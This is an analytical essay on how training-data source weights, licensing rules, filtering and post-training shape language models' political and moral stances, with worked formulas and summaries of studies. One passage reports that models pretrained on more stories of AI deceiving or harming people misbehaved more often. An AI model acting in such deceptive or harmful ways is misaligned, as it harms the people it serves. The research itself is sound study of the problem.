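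Designers differ in how openly they do this. SuperGLUE, a 2019 benchmark, averages scores on eight language tasks and was meant to measure progress towards general-purpose understanding of English. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite a critique by Raji and others that the tasks in such benchmarks seem to be chosen arbitrarily and for convenience. HELM's designers, who included a test of detecting toxic language in their later benchmark, described their tasks and metrics as contested social constructs, chosen with real uses in mind, and said the list was incomplete. They also noted that a single overall score simplifies decisions but hides the trade-offs. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li conclude that "there is no value-neutral path to benchmarks with leaderboards".

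Some researchers have tried to avoid this conclusion in IQ testing. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and he estimated a common factor behind the scores, which he called *g*. Some researchers have proposed studying *g* instead of "intelligence", so that statistics would define the subject and cultural disagreements wouldn't matter. Developers of language models could similarly weight each benchmark by how well it predicts performance on the others.

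Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li give two objections to relying on *g*, and both apply to this proposal. A general factor does not measure the more specific abilities that also interest people, such as working memory in humans or, in a language model, explaining an eviction notice. Researchers have also long worried that *g* might vary with the set of tests used. If a benchmark suite contained twenty coding tests and one dialogue test, its common factor would probably closely resemble coding ability. Somebody still has to choose the suite, and the statistics can't determine whether the ability they identify is the one worth having.

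The same paper notes that checking a benchmark against the outside world requires another choice. Researchers validate IQ scores by showing that they predict health, education or success at work, which people already care about. For a language model, developers must decide whether a legal benchmark should predict how well the model does on bar exams or how useful its advice is to tenants. The two may be correlated, but developers can't assume that they are.

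### Using only what the law and licences allow

The Common Pile accepts text only if it is in the public domain or its owner has licensed it for anyone to use, modify and share for any purpose, a rule that doesn't depend on the text's quality. The best argument for such a rule is that the compilers don't judge anyone's writing, because owners and lawmakers have already decided what is available. The rule is also practical. It produced a corpus of about 7.6 terabytes of text from 30 sources, and a 7-billion-parameter model that EleutherAI trained on a trillion tokens of it beat models with similar training budgets on more than half of the tests.

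The law does not fix where the line goes, however. EleutherAI says that it could have chosen many other standards, and compilers of similar corpora have done so:

| Corpus | Where it draws the line |
|---|---|
| Common Pile | Accepts licences that require adaptations to carry the same licence. Rejects non-commercial licences and text generated by models trained on unlicensed data. |
| KL3M | Rejects the same-licence condition too, and so consists almost entirely of government documents. |
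| Open License Corpus | Uses similar criteria to the Common Pile, but includes Hacker News threads, which have no open licence. |
| MixtureVitae | Adds government websites without explicit licences, and generated text from openly licensed models. |

*MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) sorts its sources into tiers by legal risk. It defends the use of government material as fair use, citing the material's public purpose and the small effect on any market. Another lawyer might assess that risk differently. More importantly, no statute specifies how much legal risk to accept in return for a better model, so the developer has to decide.

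EleutherAI describes the Common Pile as a step towards more ethical training data and mentions writers who never agreed to the use of their work, so it does not present the rule as neutral. Respect for owners' consent is a moral value, and a good reason for such a rule. But the rule measures consent imperfectly, as EleutherAI acknowledges, because someone who chose an open licence years ago may never have thought about language models.

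The rule also strongly affects whose writing is included. The Common Pile has many court opinions, with 40 million pages of US decisions from one project and 900,000 cases from another. Its online discussions come from Stack Exchange, comments on openly licensed software projects, and the chat logs of Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. These are mostly forums for solving technical problems. EleutherAI notes that personal blogs, hobbies and sports are poorly represented. The dataset's books include large collections published before 1929.

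A rule that ignores subject matter can produce a corpus that is strong in some subjects and weak in others. EleutherAI trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on different corpora, using 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on the Common Pile did best on two tests of academic knowledge, but on three tests of common sense it did significantly worse than models trained on The Pile or ordinary web text. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern with ten times as much training. Models trained on their corpus and on the Common Pile did about equally well on several tests of everyday reasoning, and both did worse than models trained on corpora without licence restrictions. Neither experiment shows that the missing blogs caused the difference.

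Finally, a licence can settle whether a developer may use a text, but not how often to train on it. EleutherAI trained a separate model on each sufficiently large source, then raised the weights of sources whose models performed well and lowered the rest. It assumed the small sources were high quality and trained on each of them six times in a run of a trillion tokens. It also filtered out toxic text, which the licences did not require. So even with a legal rule for which texts to include, the compilers needed benchmarks and their own sense of quality to decide how much of each to use.

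### Building several models

If people disagree about the importance of law and dialogue, a company could train one model on mixture A and another on mixture B and let customers choose. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, favour something like this. They write that what counts as better training data is "a subjective question of values and norms", and they hope developers will fit data to different communities and applications instead of assuming one universal notion of quality. They also warn that a single performance number can't convey the strengths and weaknesses of a system with so many uses.

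This proposal reduces the developer's influence more than the others do, because a law firm that picks A is applying its own priorities to its own work. A narrow aim also leaves fewer cases where two options serve it equally well and outside values have to decide between them. A model built only for legal research could therefore come closer to neutrality than a general assistant.

Somebody still decides which models to build. Serrano and colleagues note that only a small number of organizations can afford to train large models, and those organizations are unlikely to make one for every community that wants one. They would have to group users, and members of a group may disagree. A model for "legal users" has to serve landlords and tenants, and criminal lawyers as well as people with a parking fine. Most casual users would probably accept a company's default model, so choosing the default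 would matter nearly as much as choosing a single mixture does now.

### How far a defence of neutrality succeeds

Some steps in preparing a corpus improve a model for almost any purpose. EleutherAI strips out page numbers and repeated licence statements, and Nguyen and colleagues remove website menus that appear on every page. Lawyers and people who want to chat both benefit when less of a model's training goes to text like "Home | Search". Because the step helps both groups, a developer can justify it without any view about the importance of law.

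Removing exact duplicates is nearly as safe, but near-duplicates are less straightforward. EleutherAI compares documents across all its sources and treats two as duplicates if they share more than 90 percent of their 20-token sequences. Nguyen and colleagues keep near-duplicates from different sources, hoping to preserve variety of style. They cite the FineWeb-Edu team's report that removing near-duplicates across the whole corpus made its model worse. This disagreement may only be about how models learn rather than values, and experiments could resolve it for any particular target.

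Defenders can also say that once developers have fixed an aim, the rest is measurement. This is largely right if the aim is precise. "Get the highest average on these 52 tests" leaves little room for other values, and an honest search for the mixture that achieves it could be about as neutral as Phillips-Brown's definition requires. Trial runs could test even cut-offs that look arbitrary. Ettinger and colleagues discarded the bottom 40 percent of web text in each topic by quality score, and developers could compare that with discarding 30 percent, so choosing the cut-off needs no value judgment beyond those already in the test scores.

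Most aims are less precise than that. Phillips-Brown gives the example of a program that helps US courts decide whom to detain before trial. It should predict both whether defendants will commit a crime and whether they will miss a court date, but it gives each defendant one score. If one defendant is slightly more likely to commit a crime and another is slightly more likely to miss a court date, the two aims conflict, and more accurate predictions won't determine who should get the higher score. "Train a generally capable model" is a similar aim with many more parts. Phillips-Brown also notes that his definition takes the aim as given, and that an aim may favour some groups or ways of life. So a developer who is neutral with respect to the 52 tests hasn't shown that the tests are neutral among users.

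The best remaining defence is that users' purposes determine the weights. Phillips-Brown discusses the same objection for search, using a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, meaning why he stole at all. Sutton replied that banks were where the money was, which explained only why he chose banks. A page that is relevant to one of these questions may be useless for the other, so relevance always depends on what the searcher wants to know. Likewise, if a company knew that its users mostly wanted legal help, it could choose mixture A because of their purposes rather than its own.

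Phillips-Brown grants that some purposes fully determine the weighting but denies that all do. A child who looks up hurricanes out of curiosity has no particular facts in mind, so her purpose doesn't determine whether detail matters more than fame. He suspects many searches are partly like this. The reply seems at least as strong for a chatbot, which people often use without knowing exactly what they want, and even stronger for a base model that developers train before they know who will use it.

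Even if an assistant's purposes were clear, someone would still have to decide how much each one counts. Suppose 30 percent of the questions it gets are about law and 70 percent are everyday conversation. If every question counts the same, B beats A by 62.8 to 56. But a wrong answer about an eviction can lead to someone losing their home. If each legal question counts four times as much as a conversational one, law makes up 63 percent of the total weight and A wins. Usage records can show how many questions are about law, but not how much more each one should count.

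### Is neutrality worth wanting?

Phillips-Brown concludes that neutrality is the wrong goal, even where it is possible. A search engine that refuses to return child abuse images to people looking for them puts another value ahead of relevance, and is better for it. Google also departed from neutrality when it ranked its own products above more relevant ones, and the European Union fined it for doing so. The two cases differ in which value was put ahead of relevance and whether it should have been. He calls neutrality "a false ideal and a faulty shield", because it isn't good in itself and because companies use it to deflect criticism that deserves an answer.

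The same holds for corpora. The Common Pile's licence rule limits the pursuit of capability to respect authors' rights, and many people would think better of the corpus for that. A company that gave extra weight to flattering articles about itself would also be bringing in an outside value, but nobody would excuse it because every corpus reflects some value.

Phillips-Brown does allow for a more modest kind of neutrality, which he calls local. A system is locally neutral about politics if political values play no role in its results, even if other values do. Developers can achieve this, and it may be all that governments mean when they demand neutral models. It would rule out weighting forums to help a party, but not a mixture that happened to help one, for instance because the developers favoured news coverage and some parties get more of it. Someone from a neglected party could still object,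 and the developers would have to explain why they chose that mixture over others that would have served their aim equally well.

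## How far do the sources change the views a model expresses?

A mixture of sources that developers chose without any political motive may still make a model's answers lean one way. How far the answers lean depends on how closely they follow the training text. Mathematics shows what an ideal learner would take from a mixture of sources, and experiments show how closely real models match that learner.

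### Source weights as a prior

Let *c* be a prompt and *y* a possible answer. In source *i*, the text *c* occurs with probability *p*ᵢ(*c*), and *y* then follows it with probability *p*ᵢ(*y*|*c*). The source has weight *w*ᵢ. Training lowers the average of −log *m*(*y*|*c*), where *m*(*y*|*c*) is the probability that the model gives to *y*, and this average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies in the mixture. An ideal model, with unlimited capacity and unlimited text to learn from, would therefore learn

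*q*(*y*|*c*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ(*c*) *p*ᵢ(*y*|*c*) / Σ *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ(*c*).

The top line gives the frequency of *c* followed by *y*, and the bottom line gives the frequency of *c* followed by anything. Another way to write this is

*q*(*y*|*c*) = Σ *P*(*i*|*c*) *p*ᵢ(*y*|*c*), where *P*(*i*|*c*) = *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ(*c*) / Σ *w*ⱼ *p*ⱼ(*c*).

*P*(*i*|*c*) is the probability that a text beginning with *c* comes from source *i*. The second formula is Bayes' theorem, where the source weight is the prior, the probability of the source before seeing the prompt. When the prompt could belong to several kinds of writing, the weights largely determine which source's patterns the answer follows.

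Suppose a user writes, "My landlord won't fix the heating. Can I stop paying rent?" Forum text is three times as likely as legal text to contain this prompt, and no other source contains it. Answer A is a plain yes, which follows the prompt 70 percent of the time in forum text and 10 percent of the time in legal text. If forums have a weight of 20 percent and law 5 percent, then

*P*(forum|*c*) = (0.20 × 3) / (0.20 × 3 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.92,

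and the model gives answer A with probability 0.92 × 0.70 + 0.08 × 0.10, or about 65 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other weights, and for a prompt in the style of a court filing, which legal text is 1,000 times as likely as forum text to contain.

| Prompt | Forum weight | Legal weight | Probability that the prompt is forum text | Probability of answer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's question | 20% | 5% | 92% | 65% |
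| Tenant's question | 25% | 5% | 94% | 66% |
| Tenant's question | 5% | 20% | 43% | 36% |
| Court filing | 20% | 5% | 0.4% | 10% |
| Court filing | 5% | 20% | under 0.1% | 10% |

Swapping the two weights greatly changes the answer to the tenant's question but barely changes the answer to the court filing. A swap is drastic, though, because it divides the ratio of forum text to legal text by 16. Raising forums from 20 to 25 percent of the corpus, which most developers would consider a substantial change, moves the answer by less than one point. The weights also have no effect where the sources agree. If both forums and courts answered yes 70 percent of the time, the model would too, whatever the mixture.

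The probability of answer A depends only on the ratio between the sources' weights. Xie and colleagues' first run heavily cut the weights of both Stack Exchange and court opinions, but the ratio of Stack Exchange to court opinions rose only from 2.4 to 3.6, which would raise the probability of answer A from 63 to 65 percent. If the general web, which gained weight in that run, also contained the prompt, it would have much more influence on the answer.

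Questions about politics or morals are often ambiguous in this sense. "Should the city cap rents?" could open a newspaper column, a forum thread or an economics exercise, and people who ask a chatbot this question seldom say which they mean. Under the formula, the weights therefore have more influence on answers to such questions than on responses to a request to draft a legal pleading.

### Where real models depart from the ideal

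Real models have limited capacity, so they don't learn every source in proportion to its weight. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports abrupt changes in how much knowledge a model acquires when a source's share of the mixture, or the model's size, passes a threshold. The threshold frequency follows a power law in model size. The formula predicts a smooth response, in which doubling a small source's weight roughly doubles its influence. With a threshold, doubling the weight might change almost nothing, or it might determine whether the model learns the material. The paper is about knowledge, and opinions that recur in thousands of documents may not behave like rarely mentioned facts.

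Real models also generalize. Most prompts never occur word for word in the corpus, so a model relies on what it learned from similar text, which may come from a different source. When Xie and colleagues cut the share of court opinions in the training data, their model got better at predicting court opinions, which could not happen if it learned each source separately.

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) found signs of the same sharing between languages. They gave 13 models moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Under the formula, the language of a prompt should almost entirely determine which sources shape the answer, so a model's answer to an Arabic dilemma should draw on Arabic writers. The models' verdicts did vary by language. But in the reasoning that one model, Qwen 3.5, gave for its verdicts, utilitarian arguments, which judge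 an act by its consequences, were the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where arguments from duty were more common.

Farid and colleagues also searched the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, for the wording of more than 26,000 responses. Only about 3 percent of the text was a verbatim match, and the matching documents came from different parts of the corpus depending on the language. They conclude that models form shared moral abstractions from quite different training text. The low overlap is good evidence that the model wasn't copying, but weaker evidence that the documents didn't influence its views, since a model could absorb a view from many documents without repeating their wording.

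### Removing sources and filtering text

The most direct way to measure a source's effect is to train a model without it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) did this with The Pile in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They grouped its sources into nine categories and trained nine models with 1.5 billion parameters, each on everything except one category. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a small, specific dataset) and tested it on 27 sets of questions. They also used an automatic classifier to measure how often the models produced insulting, obscene or threatening text. The table compares some of these models with one trained on the whole corpus.

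| Category removed | Share of the data | Change in average question-answering score | Change in toxic-output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 1.2% | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Legal | 9.0% | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.3 | +4.2 |
| Reddit-linked web pages | 6.9% | −1.4 | −5.2 |
| Books | 6.9% | −2.7 | −6.2 |

Removing legal or social text changed little. But this is weak evidence that such text doesn't matter, because social text was such a small part of the corpus and none of the question categories was about law. Small effects are also hard to tell from chance, because there was only one model for each removal. Eight of the nine removals, including that of books, slightly improved the scores on questions about books.

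The source that most affects a model's score on a subject is not always the one about that subject. Leaving out academic papers raised the score on academic questions by 2.2 points, while leaving out the Common Crawl pages lowered it by 5.9. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the general web covers so many topics that plenty of academic information remains without the academic sources. The same is presumably true of opinions, since a developer who removed every forum would still have the columns, blogs and comment sections where people make the same arguments.

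Filtering had equally uneven results. When Longpre and colleagues removed the lowest-quality pages from C4, the models answered most kinds of question better but also produced more toxic text. Part of the reason may be that the quality a filter measures has little to do with politeness. In The Pile, books scored well for quality but contained the most profanity and sexual material. Removing toxic pages reduced toxic output, but the strictest filter, which kept 61 percent of the corpus, also lowered the average question-answering score by 2.7 points and made the model worse at recognizing toxic language.

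The corpus had a clearer effect when the researchers varied its date. They trained four models on crawls that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and tested them on news, tweets and scientific papers from different years. Each year of mismatch between the corpus and the test lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average, even after fine-tuning on examples from the same year as the test. A model with only 20 million parameters showed almost no effect. Larger models therefore seem to pick up more of what is particular to their sources, so there is reason for caution when an experiment on small models finds no effect.

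These tests show that the choice of sources affects a model's knowledge and the language it produces, and that the effect is hard to predict from a description of the source. None of the tests prompted the models for opinions.

### Further training on political text

Researchers can measure the effect on opinions more directly by further training an existing model on text with a known political slant. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, collected six bodies of text of about the same size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles, and Reddit posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political forums. They removed posts that a classifier marked as hateful, then trained two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, separately on each body of text.

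The researchers measured the effect with the political compass test, a questionnaire with 62 statements that gives one score for economic views and another for social views, each from −10 to 10. RoBERTa only fills in missing words, so they had it complete the sentence "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree". Scores generally moved left after training on left-leaning text and right after training on right-leaning text. The biggest change came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03, on the liberal side.

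Most of the shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average and news text by 0.64. News had the larger effect on the economic score, 0.90 against 0.61 for Reddit, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the topics each source covers. They also tried to produce an extreme model by using more partisan text and repeating it more often, but the scores stayed well away from 10 and −10. They suspect the original pretraining is hard to undo.

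They then trained the RoBERTa models to detect hate speech. The model trained on left-leaning Reddit text scored 89.8 on hate speech against Black people and 85.1 on hate speech against white people, while the one trained on right-leaning Reddit text scored 88.0 and 86.9. The differences between the models are small, about two points for each group, but they go in opposite directions, so an overall accuracy figure would partly hide them.

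These models are far behind today's, and the questionnaire has well-known faults, including vague statements and a focus on Western disputes. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in five-turn conversations. Simulated users argued with a model, and the researchers recorded whether it accepted the user's argument. Each kind of user defended both sides of every question. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user might oppose it as government overreach. Across four models, left-wing users had their arguments accepted 13.6 percentage points more often than right-wing users, after adjustment for the position they defended and other differences.

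To test whether training text could change this, Elbouanani and colleagues took 52,304 political articles that appear in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on the Wikipedia versions and another on the Grokipedia versions, so that only the treatment of the subjects differed. The table shows the advantage of left-wing users over right-wing users, in percentage points.

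| Model | After training on Wikipedia | After training on Grokipedia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.1 | −1.2 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.6 | +0.1 | 8.5 |

The choice between two encyclopedias was enough to remove the models' preference for left-wing users' arguments, though the choice mattered less for the larger model. This experiment is more convincing than the older one because the subjects are matched and it didn't use a questionnaire.

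Neither experiment, however, reproduces the choice developers make when they set source weights. In further training, the partisan text comes last and has a weight of 100 percent. A source with a weight of 5 percent in pretraining is mixed with the rest of the corpus, so its effect could be much smaller. The experiments show that text of a given slant can move a model's views, but the effects they found are closer to an upper limit than to a typical size.

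### Changing the corpus from the start

The better test is to change part of the pretraining corpus and leave the rest alone. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with text about AI systems in *Alignment Pretraining*. They suspected that a model trained on many stories of AI systems deceiving or harming people would learn to do the same. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on corpora with different amounts of text about AI, including synthetic documents describing AI systems that behave badly or well. The models behaved badly noticeably more often when the corpus had more documents about bad behaviour. More documents about good behaviour cut the models' misalignment score, which measures how often they behaved badly in tests, from 45 to 9 percent. Post-training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

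This is strong evidence that the choice of pretraining text can change a model's conduct, because Tice and colleagues controlled the corpus and compared the results. But their subject made an effect easier to find. The formula suggests that text about a narrow subject can dominate a model's answers on that subject even when it is a tiny part of the corpus. Suppose the added documents make up 1 percent of a corpus and are 200 times as likely as the rest to contain a prompt about how an AI system should act. They then account for (0.01 × 200) / (0.01 × 200 + 0.99), or about two-thirds, of the ideal model's answer.

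People argue about rents, immigration and abortion in every kind of source. If a developer added 1 percent of new text on immigration, it would join a large supply that already expresses several views, and by the same calculation it would have much less influence. So the result for AI doesn't apply directly to ordinary political disputes.

### The politics of existing corpora

The most detailed evidence on those disputes comes from comparing published corpora with the models trained on them. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues chose three model families with open data and no overlap between their corpora: OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, which EleutherAI trained on The Pile. They drew random samples of documents, leaving out code and mathematics, and had two language models label each document as left-leaning,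 right-leaning or neutral.

| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example conversations | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
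| Preferences between answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Around 95 percent of the documents were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets, by between 1.66 and 6.28 to one. The true imbalance may be larger, because the two language models that labeled the documents found only 59 percent of the left-leaning articles in a set of news articles rated by people, compared with 75 percent of the right-leaning ones. A cruder count, based only on which news outlets the pages came from, also leaned left in the three corpora where it was possible. The two sides also covered partly different topics. Those found only on the left included renewable energy and minority rights, and those found only on the right included taxation, Christianity and gun laws.

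Ceron and colleagues then compared opinions on eight policy issues, such as social welfare, migration and environmental protection. For each dataset they computed a stance,

*s* = (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*),

where *S* is the number of sampled documents that support a policy and *O* the number that oppose it. A stance of 1 means that every document with a view supports the policy, and −1 means that every one opposes it. For the models, they took 239 statements from online guides that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. They varied the wording and the instructions and collected 2,160 answers to each statement, because a model's answer to a single version of a political question is unreliable.

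The models' stances closely matched those in their training data. Across seven pairs of model and dataset, the correlation averaged 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. The base version of OLMo 3 scored 0.92 against its pretraining corpus, so the match existed before any post-training. Falcon2 scored 0.88. Pythia was the exception, and its correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant, partly because it gave so many invalid answers. Pythia was also the only model to favour restricting migration, by a small margin, although the documents in its training data, The Pile, lean the same way on migration as those in the other datasets.

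Each correlation rests on only eight issues, so the estimates are imprecise. Falcon2's correlation of 0.88 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.98. A correlation also doesn't measure whether a model's views are stronger than those in its corpus, so a model twice as emphatic as its corpus on every issue would still score a perfect 1. And as Ceron and colleagues point out, a correlation doesn't show that changing the data would change the model.

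They also found that the stances in the four pretraining corpora correlate at 0.96 on average. If RefinedWeb and Dolma 3 correlate at that level, Falcon2's stances must mathematically correlate at 0.71 or more with those in Dolma 3, a corpus it was never trained on. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a model's own corpus from the effect of training on English web text.

The resemblance between corpora is also evidence against large effects from curation. Documents in The Pile and Dolma 3 lean the same way on all eight issues, although one corpus was built from hand-picked sources and the other from a filtered web crawl. The two most heavily curated corpora in this comparison, Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3, had the smallest left-leaning majorities, even though Gururangan and colleagues' finding that a quality filter gave rural school newspapers lower scores might suggest that heavy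 filtering pushes a corpus to the left.

Curation did affect how strongly the documents took sides. The Pile and RefinedWeb differed significantly from the two OLMo corpora on foreign policy and economic policy. The ratios in the table also differ, and the formula gives a rough estimate of how much that matters. Suppose every left-leaning document supports some policy, every right-leaning one opposes it, and both kinds are equally likely to contain the prompt. An ideal model trained on The Pile would then support the policy 72 percent of the time, and one trained on Dolma 3 would support it 64 percent of the time. That eight-point gap would be noticeable in a survey of the two models' answers, but the two corpora are about as different as general-purpose English corpora get. Moving a few percent of the weight from forums to court opinions would presumably have a smaller effect.

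### How much text, and what the text claims

In the formula, *w*ᵢ measures how much text a source supplies, and *p*ᵢ(*y*|*c*) describes the claims in that text, so a large weight doesn't imply support for the source. A model trained on many documents about a newspaper might express distrust of it if most of those documents are complaints.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, asked twelve models from six companies to choose which of two news stories had the higher journalistic standards. The stories differed only in the outlet named as the source. The larger models strongly preferred some outlets, and they ranked the outlets similarly. In a second test, with real coverage of 3,855 events, each model chose among a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted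 with the names. The models chose right-leaning articles more often when these carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce their preferences and sometimes strengthened them.

Khan and colleagues looked for the origin of these preferences in ten widely used pretraining corpora. They counted how often each outlet's name appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards", since models might have learned to associate the two. The counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News had a high count and a low rank, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high ranks.

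This rules out a simple account in which models prefer the sources their corpora mention most. The preferences could still come from pretraining text in some other way, because the count treated praise and criticism alike, and documents that mention Fox News alongside journalistic standards may well be critical. Several of the twelve models also have unpublished training data, so the ten corpora could only approximate it. Post-training also contributes, since two models built on the same base model but post-trained differently had markedly different preferences.

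The number of documents from or about a group is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will treat that group. Adding more court opinions to the corpus would make a model write more like a judge, but whether it also came to respect judges would depend on what judges and everyone else in the corpus had written about them.

### When one source dominates

English corpora resemble each other politically because they all draw on a large and varied web. Many other languages have much less text online, and a single publisher can supply a large part of it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, studied what happens when that publisher is a government. They found that models' answers were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation, so they looked more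 closely at China.

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight and colleagues first showed that material scripted or curated by the Chinese state appears in datasets used to train language models. They then tested the mechanism by further pretraining an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on such material. To link the result to commercial models, they asked those models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English, and the answers in Chinese were more positive.

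The difference between languages might have several causes. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, a study of how models from different regions rate political figures, notes that a developer's region affects its choice of training data, the languages it supports and its rules for moderating answers. Outsiders can hardly separate these influences in a closed model. The additional pretraining helps isolate the effect of the text because it changes nothing else. It has the same limitation as the partisan training described above, though, because the model sees the new text last and without other text mixed in.

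The situation is more extreme in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) assembles 118 million articles from state media in 114 languages and measures how much of the web's text in each language they represent. The highest share, for Uyghur, is 17.8 percent. If state outlets are ten times as likely as other Uyghur text to contain a question about government policy, an ideal model trained only on Uyghur text would draw 68 percent of its answer from them. If their share were 1 percent, it would draw 9 percent. Under the same assumption, a developer who keeps the sources of Uyghur text in their natural proportions lets one government's outlets supply most of the answer to such questions. Farid and colleagues' results suggest that a multilingual model also carries over what it learned from other languages, which probably weakens the effect.

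## Does alignment training override the choice of sources?

Most people use post-trained assistants and never use a base model. Ceron and colleagues found that one base model's policy stances closely matched its pretraining corpus, but we can infer little about an assistant from this if post-training replaces those stances. Whether it does depends on how strongly post-training favours one answer over another and which questions it covers.

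### How reward tuning changes an answer

One common method uses a reward model, which developers train on human or AI preferences to score answers. They then train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from the probabilities it started with. For a prompt *c*, let *q*(*y*|*c*) be the starting probability of answer *y*, *r*(*y*) its reward and *π*(*y*|*c*) its new probability. Training looks for the *π* that maximizes

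Σ *π*(*y*|*c*) *r*(*y*) − *β* Σ *π*(*y*|*c*) log(*π*(*y*|*c*) / *q*(*y*|*c*)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. Together they equal

−*β* Σ *π*(*y*|*c*) log(*π*(*y*|*c*) / (*q*(*y*|*c*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*))),

which is largest when *π* is proportional to the expression it is divided by. The ideal result of tuning is therefore

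*π*(*y*|*c*) = *q*(*y*|*c*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the same formula with *β* defined the other way up. They note that direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preferences without a separate reward model, has the same objective.

The source weights enter through *q*. In the earlier example, a tenant asks whether to stop paying rent. Answer A, a plain yes, had a probability of 65 percent when forums had a weight of 20 percent and law 5 percent, and 36 percent when those weights were swapped. Suppose there is only one other answer and *β* is 1.

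| Reward advantage of the other answer | Probability of A, forum-heavy corpus | Probability of A, law-heavy corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 25% |
| 5 | about 1% | 0.4% |

When the answers are rewarded equally, tuning changes nothing. A modest advantage for one answer lowers both probabilities but leaves the gap between the two models almost as wide. A large advantage makes the models nearly indistinguishable on this question, so alignment training can override the choice of sources when it strongly favours one answer.

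Even then, the effect of the sources remains. Tuning multiplies the odds of A by the same factor in both models, so the odds stay 3.4 times as high in the forum-heavy model as in the law-heavy one, whatever the reward. On a related question where both answers receive the same reward, the models would differ as much as they did before tuning.

The penalty matters as much as the reward, because only *r*/*β* appears in the formula. An advantage of 0.5 with a *β* of 0.1 has the same effect as an advantage of 5 with a *β* of 1. Dierking and colleagues warn that tuning can therefore turn a slight majority among the people rating answers into a strong preference. Reward models usually assume that when two answers' scores differ by *d*, raters choose the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*d*)). If 55 percent of raters prefer the other answer to A, the gap is only 0.2, but with a *β*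 of 0.1 it cuts A from 65 to 20 percent in the forum-heavy model and from 36 to 7 percent in the law-heavy one.

Supervised fine-tuning instead trains a model to reproduce example answers. On the prompts it covers, the ideal result gives the example answer a probability of one, regardless of *q*. On other prompts, the result depends on how the model generalizes, which no simple formula predicts. The reward formula doesn't account for generalization either, because it treats every prompt separately. It also takes the rewards as given.

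### When post-training determines the answers

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions during post-training. They started with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and at regular intervals asked each one 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. They used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive of the topic, opposed to it or neutral.

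Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and a chatbot, raised the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, and almost all of that change happened in the first tenth of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers that a language model generated, hardly changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 15 points.

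The datasets had leanings similar to those of the models fine-tuned on them. Of the relevant examples that Bhatia and colleagues sampled, 72.3 percent in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent in Alpaca were supportive. They think WildChat is neutral because GPT-3.5, the chatbot in its conversations, tended to avoid taking sides. Both datasets are used mainly to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them particular opinions. So where fine-tuning overrides the pretraining sources, it may only replace them with another set of texts that nobody chose for their politics.

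Training on two popular preference datasets usually changed opinions less. Their preferred and rejected answers differ mainly in length, tone or style, and seldom in opinion. This is the case of equal rewards, in which the formula predicts no change. Bhatia and colleagues call the shifts minimal, but one training method raised support on climate change by 27 points.

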